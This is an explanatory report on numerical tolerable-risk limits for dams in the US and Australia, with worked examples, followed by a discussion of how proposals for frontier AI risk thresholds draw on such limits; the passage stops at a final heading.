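# Dam safety risk limits as precedents for frontier AI risk thresholds

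## What are tolerable-risk guidelines for dams, and where did they come from?

Tolerable-risk guidelines for dams are numerical limits on a dam's probability of failure and on the number of deaths expected from it per year. Engineering bodies and government agencies in Australia, Canada and the United States began writing them in the 1990s to help decide which dams need work and how urgently. The guidelines address how small a chance of mass death is small enough, a question that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) also face.

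In frontier AI, a risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold is stated as something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and a model that reaches it needs extra safeguards. The dam guidelines are risk thresholds, and some writers on AI cite them for that reason.

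Three of the bodies behind the guidelines come up repeatedly. The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD) is a voluntary association of organisations and professionals with an interest in dams. The Bureau of Reclamation is a US federal agency that stores water across the western states. It has 360 dams and dikes whose failure could do serious harm, according to its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022). The US Army Corps of Engineers, the other large federal dam owner, adopted risk guidelines later.

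### Judging dams by engineering standards

Before the 1970s, American engineers judged dams almost entirely against fixed standards. *Independent External Peer Review of the Risk Policies and Methodologies* (France, Baecher and colleagues, 2020), a review of three federal agencies' practice conducted after the 2017 spillway incident at Oroville Dam in California, describes the process. An engineer inspected the dam for seepage, settlement or cracking and calculated how it would behave under a flood, an earthquake or an ordinary full reservoir. The engineer then classed the dam as safe or unsafe depending on whether the results met set figures. The spillway had to pass a design flood, which could be anything from the 100-year flood to the "probable maximum flood". A slope needed a factor of safety, roughly the ratio of its strength to the load on it, of perhaps 1.5 in normal operation and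 1.0 to 1.2 in an earthquake.

This verdict depended little on how many people lived downstream. American practice calls a dam "high hazard" if its failure would probably kill at least one person. The design flood increased with the hazard class, but the classes were broad, so engineers typically applied the same requirements to a dam that might kill one person as to one that might kill thousands. The profession broadly agreed on standards for spillways, slopes and stresses, but not for seepage and internal erosion, in which water carries soil away from inside or beneath the dam, so there the verdict depended on an engineer's judgement.

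### The terms, with one imaginary dam

Suppose a dam can fail in two ways. Each year, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a large flood overtops the dam and washes it out, killing 200 people. There is also a 5 in 100,000 chance each year that water slowly erodes the foundation until the dam breaches, killing 10. Each of these is a failure mode, a specific chain of events that could release the reservoir.

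The *annual failure probability* is the estimated chance that the dam fails in a given year. For the imaginary dam it is 6 in 100,000, the sum of the two modes. (Adding them slightly overcounts if both could happen together.) To estimate a single mode, Bureau of Reclamation analysts break the chain into events E1 to En and multiply:

P(failure) = P(E1) × P(E2 | E1) × … × P(En | E1 … En−1)

The first event is usually a load, such as a flood of a given size. Each later term is the chance of the next step, given that all the earlier ones have happened. Panels of experts estimate many of these chances by judgement, because no two dams are alike and few have failed.

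*Expected annual life loss* is the yearly probability of each failure mode times its estimated deaths, summed over all the failure modes. Here it is (200 × 0.00001) + (10 × 0.00005), or 0.0025 deaths a year. That averages one death every 400 years, though in practice there would be no deaths for a very long time and then many at once.

*Individual risk* is the yearly chance that the hazard kills a particular person, usually the one most exposed. If a dam has a 6 in 100,000 chance of failing each year, and a caretaker who lives just below it would die in half of all failures, the caretaker's individual risk is 3 in 100,000. The Bureau of Reclamation instead uses the annual failure probability as a stand-in for individual risk, which assumes that the most exposed person is always in harm's way (*Governance and Guidelines*, 2019).

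*Societal risk* is the yearly chance of a single event that kills many people, considered together with the number killed. For this dam, that is a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 200 people at once. It doesn't depend on who they are, so itinerant campers count the same as permanent residents, as ANCOLD (1998) put it in a paper on its own criteria. Analysts plot societal risk on an *F-N chart*, a graph of the yearly probability F of an event that kills N or more people. The imaginary dam's line would have steps: F is 6 in 100,000 for N up to 10, 1 in 100,000 for N from 11 to 200, and zero for larger N.

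A limit on such a chart is a line that falls from left to right, with both axes logarithmic. If the line has a slope of minus one, the permitted probability halves whenever the death toll doubles, so probability times deaths stays constant. ANCOLD, following the risk analyst Rowe, calls this "risk neutral". A steeper line is "risk averse". The permitted probability then falls by more than half with each doubling, which reflects the view that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each.

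*Tolerable risk* is risk that people live with for the sake of a benefit, provided that somebody monitors it and reduces it where practicable. A town might tolerate the 6 in 100,000 because the dam supplies its water, as long as the owner keeps inspecting the dam. In *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation's Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011), the Bureau of Reclamation declined to use the word "tolerable" because its risk numbers are approximate and different teams produce them by different methods, which would make a hard line between tolerable and intolerable difficult to define. Its guidelines refer instead to increasing or decreasing "justification to reduce or better understand the risks".

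The last term, *ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), is the duty to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the gain. An owner whose dam is within the limit may therefore still have to reduce its risk further. The Bureau of Reclamation gives an example of a disproportionate step: rebuilding an entire spillway to cut the annual failure probability from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million.

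### From Teton to the revisions of 2022

In 1976 the Bureau of Reclamation's Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed. Eleven people died, and it was the first dam the agency had lost in nearly 75 years, according to the Bureau's *The Teton Basin Project*. Congress passed the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act in 1978, and the agency's dam safety programme exists mainly to carry it out. In 1979 a committee of federal agencies, which the President had commissioned, issued general guidelines for dam safety. The committee treated risk-based analysis as a recent addition to the engineer's tools and urged the agencies to research it.

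J. L. Von Thun, an engineer at the Bureau of Reclamation, did the first substantial piece of that work there in 1985. He objected to using a single failure rate for all dams, and sorted the historical record by type of dam, height, date of construction and region. According to the Bureau's later summary, the overall rate was about 1.4 failures per 10,000 dam-years, and most categories with enough dams to count fell between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. Earth dams under 50 feet high in the eastern states dominated the total because there were so many of them. A Stanford thesis by G. A. Hatem from the same year put the overall rate at 2.6 per 10,000, and the rate for dams that had already survived five years at 1.1 per 10,000.

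Rates of this sort describe a population of dams, but an owner has to decide about a particular one. The agency therefore began listing the ways a particular dam could fail, a method reliability engineers had used since the 1940s, and in the 1990s it began assigning probabilities to them. Once it had numbers for each dam, it needed something to compare them with.

ANCOLD published interim criteria in 1994. The Bureau of Reclamation followed with interim guidelines dated 4 April 1997, which France and colleagues identify as the first of their kind in the United States, and revised them in 2003 and 2011. Its reasoning drew partly on the failure of Teton Dam, the agency's only collapse in about 10,300 dam-years of operation up to that point, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. It set its guideline for annual failure probability at that rate so that any dam within the guideline would do better than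 the agency's own record. One event is weak evidence for a rate, but the wider American statistics give a similar order of magnitude.

The Corps of Engineers relied on engineering standards until the early 2000s. Hurricane Katrina, which overwhelmed the New Orleans levees in 2005, sped up its change of approach, and the Corps issued a regulation with tolerable-risk guidelines in 2011 and updated it in 2014. In 2015 the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued risk-management guidelines for all federal agencies that own or regulate dams. A year later the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates private and local hydropower dams, published interim guidance that its licensees could follow instead of the old standards.

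Both pioneers revised their guidelines in 2022. ANCOLD replaced its 2003 edition but left the framework essentially unchanged. The Bureau of Reclamation kept its basic values, simplified its chart and extended the ALARP duty to all dams, whatever their estimated risk. Its 2011 guidelines had applied that duty chiefly to dams with a failure probability below one in a million and a possible death toll above 1,000.

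### What the dam bodies borrowed

Almost all of the ideas behind tolerable-risk guidelines for dams came from other fields. ANCOLD traces the societal-risk limit to F. R. Farmer, who proposed criteria for siting nuclear power stations in Britain in 1967. Farmer plotted probability against the size of a radioactive release rather than the number of deaths, and argued for a limit line with a slope steeper than minus one.

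ANCOLD's 1994 curves also came from the nuclear industry, for which Higson had proposed the criterion they were based on in 1990. ANCOLD wrote in 1998 that, as far as it knew, no other jurisdiction had adopted them. It chose them partly because, at low death tolls, they started at probabilities consistent with its existing engineering guidelines. They also grew steeper as the toll rose, which seemed closer to what communities want. Governments and companies spend heavily after an accident with many deaths, such as the Granville rail disaster in Sydney, and national accident statistics tend to bend the same way. This is evidence about how people react to disasters, but it does not establish where the limit should be, and ANCOLD admitted that the matter was "difficult and controversial". Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had considered a numerical criterion for societal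 risk in 1989 and decided against one.

The Bureau of Reclamation describes ANCOLD's 1994 limit differently, as a line of constant expected loss, 0.001 lives a year, that becomes flat at a probability of one in a million. ANCOLD's own description, which includes a drawing of the curve, is the better authority. The difference matters because the Bureau chose a slope of minus one for its own guideline, and so did not adopt the extra aversion to large disasters that had drawn ANCOLD to Higson.

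ALARP is older and comes from British law. France and colleagues cite work that traces it to the Leeds Act of 1848, but the usual authority is *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 coal-mining case. The court weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer would be excused only if that sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Hartford's *Tolerability of Risk and ALARP* describes how that principle acquired numbers. Hartford works for the Canadian utility BC Hydro and drew on long correspondence with John Rimington, the former head of the Health and Safety Executive. The public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which reported in 1987, found that ALARP had no clear or widely understood meaning and asked why the public should accept the risk that remained. Rimington's group replied in 1988 with *The Tolerability of Risk from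 Nuclear Power Stations*. The group looked at the risks people already accepted and set the upper limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, about the worst that British workers ordinarily faced. The regulator set a limit ten times stricter for members of the public, at 1 in 10,000 a year.

That last figure is also the usual dam limit for the most exposed person, and it was among ANCOLD's values in 1994. The Bureau of Reclamation counted its adoption by other organisations as a main reason for choosing it. Agreement among dam bodies is therefore weaker support for the number than it appears, because several of them were reading the same British documents and each other's work.

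Accounts differ on who brought the British approach to dams. Hartford credits his own employer, for a 1993 report, while the Bureau of Reclamation credits ANCOLD with extending ALARP to dams. Both may be right, because Hartford is writing about the whole tolerability framework and the Bureau only about ALARP.

Hartford's more serious point is that the framework fits dams poorly. Rimington told him that it assumes a "malleable" risk, one that the operator can keep reducing at reasonable cost as parts wear out and technology improves. That is true of a chemical works, but a dam stands for a century and is usually very expensive to strengthen. Rimington did not think the approach invalid for dams, and considered it sensible to set an overall numerical goal, design to it, and then check that the risk does not grow. On this view, the numbers transfer well enough to a new dam, but steady risk reduction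 is hard to achieve at existing dams that are not already very safe, and most of the guidelines are for existing dams.

Rimington also regarded accepting any remaining risk as a political decision that neither engineers nor dam owners could make alone. France and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the American guidelines. The agencies had carefully compared their limits with foreign practice and with the everyday risks Americans face, but no public or political process had approved the limits, and the reviewers advised the agencies to describe them as agency policy.

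## What limits do the three bodies set, and how is a dam judged against them?

The Bureau of Reclamation, the Corps of Engineers and ANCOLD use similar numbers for existing dams. All three start from a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and allow a lower probability of failure as the possible death toll rises. They differ on very large death tolls, new dams, and how strictly an owner must meet the limits.

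### The Bureau of Reclamation's line

The Bureau of Reclamation's 2022 guideline is a single line on a chart of annual failure probability against estimated deaths. The line is flat at 1 in 10,000 a year for failures that would kill up to 10 people. Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, it slopes down to keep expected deaths at 0.001 a year, so the guideline for a failure that would kill 100 people is 1 in 100,000 a year. Above 1,000 deaths, the line is flat again at 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

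The 1 in 10,000 level gives everyone downstream the same basic protection, however many people live there. The agency defends the figure by comparing it with the average American's yearly chance of dying from any cause. In 2019, 2,854,838 people died out of a US population of about 328 million, a rate of about 0.009. That is about 90 times the guideline, so a dam that just meets the guideline adds little to the average person's risk. Older people account for most deaths, however, so the same dam would increase a child's risk by a much larger proportion. A 2019 manual by the Bureau of Reclamation and the Corps plots death rates by age, and 1 in 10,000 is below the rate at every age, though by a far smaller margin for children. The comparison shows that the added risk is small, but whether it is worth imposing depends on what the dam provides.

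The agency attaches little importance to the exact slope or to the choice of 10 deaths as the point where the slope starts. It cares more that dams capable of causing mass casualties meet a higher standard than other dams.

The agency truncates the line at one in a million so that dams already below that probability don't compete for funds with dams that are more likely to fail. Many of its dams have failure probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and one in a million, and reducing the risk at those dams is usually more straightforward. The agency still expects its engineers to look harder for practicable improvements as the potential death toll grows.

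### The Corps of Engineers' tests

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Safety of Dams* (2014) applies several numerical tests to each dam. The annual probability of failure and the individual risk, which the Corps estimates separately, must each be below 1 in 10,000. Expected loss of life must be below 0.001 lives per year, and the dam's F-N curve must stay under a sloping line that the Corps adapted from Australian practice.

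The Corps counts only "incremental" deaths, meaning those the same flood would not have caused if the dam had held. It separately estimates deaths from floods without a breach. If a failure could kill 1,000 or more people, the Corps requires an official review of the dam's benefits and risks, even when the estimated probability is below one in a million.

The Corps' wording is stricter than the Bureau of Reclamation's. Risk above a limit is "unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances", and the Corps should reduce it to the limit regardless of cost. The exception applies when the government tolerates a higher risk because of a dam's special benefits to society.

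These tests belong to one of four broader guidelines, which the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Incorporating Life Safety in to Planning Studies* (2019) sets out for levees:

- Understanding the risk: the risk should be commensurate with the benefits. The numerical limits inform this judgement, along with economic and environmental losses.
- Building risk awareness: the levee's operator and the community should have the best available information about the risk.
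- Fulfilling daily responsibilities: those in charge should inspect and maintain the structure and keep a tested emergency plan.
- Actions to reduce risk: the Corps should consider whether any cost-effective and acceptable measures remain.

A structure can therefore meet every numerical limit and still fall short because nobody has told the town about the risk. Conversely, under the guideline on reducing risk, the Corps may tolerate a risk above the limit if no cost-effective or acceptable measure remains, treating that as an exceptional circumstance. This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 instruction to reach the limit regardless of cost.

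The 2014 regulation is still the Corps' main document on dam safety. A bulletin from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2022) extended the tolerable-risk guidelines to all dam and levee designs. The Corps has since replaced that bulletin with another, which it plans to incorporate into the regulation.

### ANCOLD's limits and how two states apply them

For existing dams, ANCOLD limits individual risk to 1 in 10,000 a year. Its societal limit falls from 1 in 1,000 a year for one or more deaths to 1 in 10,000 for ten or more and 1 in 100,000 for 100 or more, then stays flat. For new dams and major enlargements, all of these limits are ten times lower. These figures come from ANCOLD's 2003 edition, as the Bureau of Reclamation and the Corps restated them in their joint manual. ANCOLD's 2022 edition kept essentially the same framework.

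ANCOLD truncated the limit because it judged the flat part to be the lowest risk that current knowledge, dam technology and estimation methods could realistically assure. Many existing dams were built when technology was very poor, and nobody can practicably bring them up to modern standards. ANCOLD saw abandoning such dams as the only alternative to accepting the truncation.

| | Bureau of Reclamation | Corps of Engineers | ANCOLD, existing dams | ANCOLD, new dams |
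|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual failure probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | No separate limit | No separate limit |
| Individual risk | Failure probability stands in for it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Sloping part of the societal limit | 0.001 expected deaths a year | 0.001 expected deaths a year, plus an F-N line | F-N line through 1 in 10,000 at 10 deaths | F-N line through 1 in 100,000 at 10 deaths |
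| Very large death tolls | Flat at 1 in 1,000,000 from 1,000 deaths | Official review from 1,000 deaths | Flat at 1 in 100,000 from 100 deaths | Flat at 1 in 1,000,000 from 100 deaths |

ANCOLD's limits bind an owner only where a government adopts them. In Victoria, the Minister for Water issues each public water corporation a statement of obligations that refers to ANCOLD's guidelines. The state's Department of Energy, Environment and Climate Action (DEECA) explains how to meet them. DEECA's *Guidance Note on Dam Safety Management* (2024) calls ANCOLD's line the "Limit of Tolerability". An owner must first get the dam below the line as quickly as possible, and then reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The risk is not tolerable until the owner has done both. The second duty also appears in the state's workplace safety law and closely resembles ALARP.

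DEECA wants the best estimate of a dam's risk to be clearly below the limit. Past advice was to leave a margin of roughly a factor of three. The department now considers a proper uncertainty analysis essential because uncertainty varies so much between dams.

New South Wales law requires the comparison. The NSW Government's *Dams Safety Regulation 2019* (2019) requires owners of the dams it covers to assess each dam's societal and individual risk ratings at least every five years. Dams Safety NSW's *Societal and individual risk rating methodology* (2022) defines the societal rating as the highest value of F times N on the dam's F-N curve. Separate charts give the thresholds for existing and proposed dams.

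For individual risk, the owner multiplies the annual probability of a failure scenario by the share of time the person spends in the flood zone, the chance that the person does not evacuate, and the chance that the flood then kills them. The owner does this separately for waking and sleeping hours and adds the results. The New South Wales method rates a dam by its worst single scenario, whereas the Corps combines all failure modes, so a dam with several moderate weaknesses gets a lower risk figure under the New South Wales method.

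One dam in WaterNSW's *Annual Dams Safety Standards Reports 2025* (2025) is below the threshold, with an individual rating of about 1.7 in 100 million and a societal rating of 0.0000017. Hunter Water (2023), another utility in the state, reported that its Chichester dam was above the threshold for some scenarios in its first assessment under the new rules.

### A worked example

Suppose an existing dam has two failure modes. Internal erosion has a probability of 4 in 100,000 a year and would kill 20 people. Overtopping in a large flood has a probability of 5 in a million a year and would kill 300.

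The total annual failure probability is 0.00004 + 0.000005 = 0.000045, which is less than half the American limit of 0.0001. The expected number of deaths per year is (0.00004 × 20) + (0.000005 × 300) = 0.0008 + 0.0015 = 0.0023. That is more than twice the limit of 0.001, so the dam does not pass. Overtopping accounts for a ninth of the failure probability but almost two-thirds of the expected deaths.

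If a larger spillway cut the probability of overtopping to 5 in 10 million, expected life loss would fall to 0.0008 + 0.00015 = 0.00095, and the dam would pass.

The Bureau of Reclamation would put this dam on an *f-N chart*, which has a separate point for each failure mode. Here f is the probability of that mode alone and N is the number of deaths it would cause. The point for internal erosion lies just below the guideline, which is 5 in 100,000 at 20 deaths. The point for overtopping lies above the guideline, which is about 3.3 in a million at 300 deaths. The agency also plots the dam's total risk, using the summed failure probability and the summed life loss. For this dam, that point falls at 51 deaths, a number that no actual failure would cause and that the agency does not use in its assessment.

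An F-N chart adds up the probabilities instead. F is 4.5 in 100,000 for N up to 20, and 5 in a million for N from 21 to 300. This curve is below the Corps' line until N reaches 200, and above it from there to 300.

Overtopping is the problem on both charts, but the two charts can give different results. Suppose the overtopping risk came from two separate modes, such as a flood too large for the spillway and a gate that jams during a smaller flood, each with a probability of 2.5 in a million and 300 deaths. Each point on the f-N chart would be below the line, although the danger to the town would be the same. The F-N curve would not change, because it adds the probabilities of all failures that could kill 300 or more people. The Bureau of Reclamation also plots the total to guard against this.

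Passing the F-N test does not guarantee that expected life loss is within its limit either. If the probability of overtopping fell only to 3 in a million, the whole F-N curve would be below the Corps' line, but expected life loss would still exceed its limit, at 0.0017 lives a year. Expected annual life loss is the sum of F over every value of N from 1 upwards, so a curve that stays close to the line over a wide range of N can produce a large total. This is a good reason for the Corps to use both tests.

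In an example from the joint manual by the Bureau of Reclamation and the Corps, one failure mode could kill either 34 or 225 people, depending on how it unfolded. An f-N chart shows it as a single point at the weighted average of 43 deaths, whereas an F-N curve shows the chance of 225. This suggests that F-N charts convey information that f-N charts don't, at least when a single failure mode has widely varying consequences. The Bureau of Reclamation nevertheless uses only f-N charts, which its decision-makers find easier to understand, and does not consider that F-N charts convey unique information.

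In Australia, the imaginary dam would pass without any change to its spillway, though its owner would still have to apply ALARP. ANCOLD's limit for existing dams stays at 1 in 100,000 for 100 or more deaths, so the dam's 5-in-a-million chance of killing 300 people is below it, and the rest of the dam's curve is below the limit too. A new dam with the same risks would fail, because the limit at 20 deaths would be 5 in a million and the dam's estimated probability is nine times that.

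### When a dam is above the line

A result above the limit does not determine what the owner should do, because the estimates are rough. At the Bureau of Reclamation, specialists estimate the chances of floods and earthquakes in advance. A team then estimates how the dam would respond. It usually starts from even odds or a historical frequency and adjusts for factors that make each step in that response more or less likely. Estimates of deaths generally come from about 60 past floods, sorted by severity and by how much warning people had. None of those floods quickly inundated a very large city.

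The Bureau of Reclamation argues that an error of a factor of two or three should make little practical difference, because the numbers are only part of the decision. The dam in the worked example differs from the limit by a factor of 2.3, which is within that range. The argument holds only if the agency considers more than the chart when it decides.

The agency's main tool for doing so is the *dam safety case*, a written argument for a decision. It reconciles the risk estimates with the dam's design, construction, condition and performance. It also addresses confidence, which the agency defines as how unlikely new information is to change the result in a way that matters. Confidence can be high even when an estimate is very uncertain, if the whole plausible range is on one side of the line. A well-founded case can justify taking no further action for now at a dam above the line, or doing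 work at a dam below it.

The engineers who write the case recommend a decision, which senior officials accept or reject. The agency asks for a "definitive, rather than balanced" case. Such a case is easier to act on but could also hide doubts, so an advisory team reviews the recommendations before they reach the officials.

The next step depends largely on confidence in the estimate. When the estimated risk is high but confidence is low, the joint manual recommends collecting data and estimating the risk again. For the imaginary dam, that might mean an updated flood study. When the estimated risk and confidence are both high, the owner should start planning to reduce the risk.

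The Bureau of Reclamation also gives each dam a priority rating from 1 (immediate) to 5 (low), but only after the team has made its case for or against action. A dam rated 1 usually has an extremely high estimated risk and direct evidence of a condition that could lead to failure. A dam whose relatively high risk comes mainly from a rare event typically gets a 3, so the imaginary dam would probably get a 3 too, though it might get a 4 if confidence were low. The Corps has a similar system of classes.

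Permanent repairs take years, so owners use interim measures. Cheap options include closer monitoring, emergency exercises and stockpiles of repair materials at the dam. Lowering the reservoir can reduce the risk further, but it means losing water or power. The Bureau of Reclamation does not require interim measures to bring the risk below its guideline. DEECA asks owners to aim for that, and gives them one year for measures such as operating restrictions and two years for temporary structural work. A major upgrade can take up to about ten years, and a programme covering all of an owner's dams can take up to 20. A dam can therefore operate above its limit for years while its owner complies with the guidance.

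When the Bureau of Reclamation modifies a dam, its rule of thumb is to aim for a tenth of the guideline values, which leaves room for errors in the estimates and for new houses downstream. The imaginary dam's new spillway would leave its expected life loss at 0.00095, just under the limit of 0.001 but far above the target of 0.0001. To reach that target, the agency would also have to reduce the risk from internal erosion, which accounts for 0.0008 by itself. It might accept a smaller reduction if reaching the target would more than double the cost and the money could do more good elsewhere.

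### ALARP below the line

The Bureau of Reclamation applies ALARP after the team has finished its safety case. The team then looks for worthwhile improvements that the case did not justify, including cheap ones whose effect on the estimated risk is too small to measure.

The US Army Corps of Engineers takes a more economic approach. It subtracts the property damage and other economic losses a measure would avert from the measure's cost, then divides the result by the number of statistical lives saved. The case for the measure is stronger when this net cost per life is below the value the US Department of Transportation places on a statistical life. The Corps also considers how far the risk is below the limit, whether the dam follows established engineering practice, and what the community thinks.

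This calculation often gives a weak case for further work. A dam at the limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year would cause an average of 0.1 deaths over a century. Eliminating that risk for $5 million would cost $50 million per statistical life saved, before subtracting avoided property damage. If cost per life were the only test, owners would therefore do little once risk is below the limit, which is one reason established good practice counts separately. Victoria makes good practice a primary consideration and excludes affordability when judging whether an owner has done enough to protect life.

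ALARP also covers events for which no numerical limit exists. The 2017 incident at Oroville Dam forced more than 180,000 people to evacuate, and reconstruction cost over $1 billion, although the dam did not breach. The Bureau of Reclamation now assesses such incidents but has no threshold for them, so its engineers recommend whatever risk reductions are practicable.

Designers also may not add risk to a dam just because its estimated risk is below the guideline. The Bureau of Reclamation forbids them to remove standard safety features to save money, even if the estimated risk would stay below the guideline. It also wants changes in reservoir operations to cause no appreciable increase in total risk. Senior officials can accept an increase after weighing the benefits, but the agency generally rejects a change that would add significant risk it cannot effectively mitigate.

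## How has work on AI risk thresholds used the dam guidelines?

Most work on AI risk thresholds has not used the dam guidelines directly. Two papers that began the discussion in 2024 took their figures from surveys of many industries, which mostly cover chemical plants, pipelines and dangerous cargo and barely mention dams. A later report mentions American dams as an example of regulation that followed disaster. Only a 2025 online post cites the Bureau of Reclamation's guideline itself.

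### A number for Anthropic's safety levels

In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that sorted its models into AI safety levels (ASLs), an idea borrowed from laboratory biosafety levels. If a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, it would move up a level and Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and misuse. ASL-3 began at a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse. A provisional ASL-4 began where AI had become the primary source of risk in a major area such as biological weapons.

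Experts could easily disagree about whether a model had reached either level. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed attaching probabilities to the levels, based on limits for societal risk in other industries. Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe included thousands of deaths, so they looked at limits for events that kill 1,000 people or more. The maximum probability that regulators tolerated ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. Many regulators also set a "broadly acceptable" level, generally 100 times lower, below which they normally ask for no further reduction.

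They very tentatively proposed starting ASL-4 somewhere in the range of maximum limits and ASL-3 at a hundredth of whatever value a company chose. At the lenient end of that range, a model would reach ASL-4 once it created a yearly chance of catastrophe above 1 in 10,000, and ASL-3 at 1 in a million.

These probabilities describe a model before the company adds safeguards, whereas a dam limit applies to the dam with its spillway and drains in place. The proposal therefore turns a limit on the risk people face into a trigger for adding safeguards. Anderson-Samways and colleagues separately recommended that companies keep reducing risk until it falls below a preset level, which is closer to how a dam owner uses a limit.

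They believed that Anthropic's thresholds were probably looser than anything in the surveyed range. To become the primary source of biological risk, AI has to add at least as much risk as already exists without it. One 2017 estimate put the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster with over 1,000 deaths above 1 in 100, which is 100 times the most lenient limit. A threshold relative to existing risk also changes whenever that risk does. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, AI would have to add another 10% before ASL-4 applied. If the non-AI risk fell far enough, ASL-4 would apply to a model that had become no more dangerous. A company could also pick whichever estimate of existing risk suited it.

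Their alternative still measures *marginal risk*, the increase that an AI system causes over a baseline, but states it as an absolute amount, such as an extra 0.01 percentage points of yearly probability. This keeps the threshold fixed, but applying it still requires estimating what would have happened without the AI system, which is hard for events that have rarely or never occurred.

### Three thresholds and what each is for

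In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) asked the more basic question of how a company should use a risk threshold once it has one. They compared risk thresholds with two substitutes that are easier to apply.

A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. A company can measure training compute easily and forecast it early, but it is a poor indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer scrutiny. They would make capability thresholds the main trigger for extra safeguards, since these are a better guide to danger. However, the harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold takes all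 of these factors into account and is in theory the best basis for a decision, but nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably.

A company can use a risk threshold directly by estimating a model's risk before release, comparing the estimate with the threshold, and adding safeguards until the estimate is low enough. This is the usual practice in other industries and resembles how a dam owner checks a design. The company can also use the risk threshold indirectly, to set its capability thresholds. It would choose the risk threshold, map the paths from a capability to the harm, and find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold without safeguards. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to set general requirements for power plants.

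Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1 million chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people or more, and that ten groups attempt such an attack each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 10 million. The capability threshold would be the level of biological skill at which the model raises that chance by more than this amount. No feasible trial with volunteers could detect such a small difference, so the company would have to rely on expert judgement about each step between the model's advice and the deaths.

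### Whether the number should decide

Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds mainly because the harm falls largely on people outside the company. A limit stated in deaths or economic damage addresses that harm, whereas a capability threshold may restrict something harmless. A common unit also lets a company compare cyberattacks with biological weapons and allocate its safety effort consistently, although Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would achieve this without any limit. The limit adds an obligation to act on the estimates. A company that sets the limit in advance also can't wait for the result and then declare it acceptable. Because a risk threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, regulators can leave companies to find better or cheaper ones as the technology changes.

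The main argument against risk thresholds is that AI risk is hard to estimate reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers understand poorly how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues think better methods and records of near misses would help, but regard unreliable estimates as the main limitation for now.

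A firm limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They can't adjust the limit to fit the result, but the estimates are uncertain enough to leave them plenty of room to lower the result instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. Separate assessors could each estimate one stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the pathogen or releasing it, without estimating the total. This would make it harder for any one person to bias the overall estimate, though whoever chooses the stages and combines the estimates would still have considerable influence.

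Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for a developer to answer for every consequence. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law often deals with this problem by specifying which consequences count. Regulators could start with single events that cause large-scale harm and involve no other company that could be held accountable. A further objection is that nobody can agree on the value of a life or the interests of future generations. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

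They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates become more reliable. A company whose estimated risk exceeds a limit might have to commission further tests by outsiders, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. When a company uses the limit to set its capability thresholds, it should also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several independent layers of defence. It could leave a capability threshold unchanged after an unfavourable risk estimate if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability had substantial benefits.

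This is close to the Bureau of Reclamation's practice, in which a well-founded safety case can justify taking no action for now at a dam above the guideline. In both settings, this discretion allows some of the motivated reasoning that a limit is supposed to prevent. The Bureau has an advisory team that reviews its engineers' cases. The outside testers and regulatory vetoes that Koessler and colleagues suggest would provide a similar check, but a company that only had to notify its own board would face a much weaker one.

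### What the limit should cover

Whoever sets a risk limit must first decide which events count towards it. American launch regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted separate AI limits for biological misuse, cyber misuse and other dangers. If a company applied the full surveyed limit to each of five such categories, it could impose five times the risk the limit was meant to allow.

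A risk threshold also depends on the period and area it covers. Koessler and colleagues note that a yearly period would suit business planning but could miss a weapons project that takes several years. US nuclear regulators count deaths within a set distance of a plant, but an AI service can cause harm anywhere, so its limit may need to cover the whole world.

Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to use marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but the baseline for measuring it could include or exclude AI systems already on the market. If it also included the systems that competitors were expected to release, each company could justify a reckless release by predicting that the others would be reckless.

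Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, as the dam bodies largely did. Few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. The main exception is shipping, where regulators calculated the ratio of aviation's benefits, measured by company revenue, to the deaths it risks, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a cost-benefit analysis because no other industry offers comparable benefits, though revenue would miss many of them, including fundamental scientific advances. They would prefer regulators to set the limits because companies don't bear most of the harm.

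### How far dams figure in the surveys

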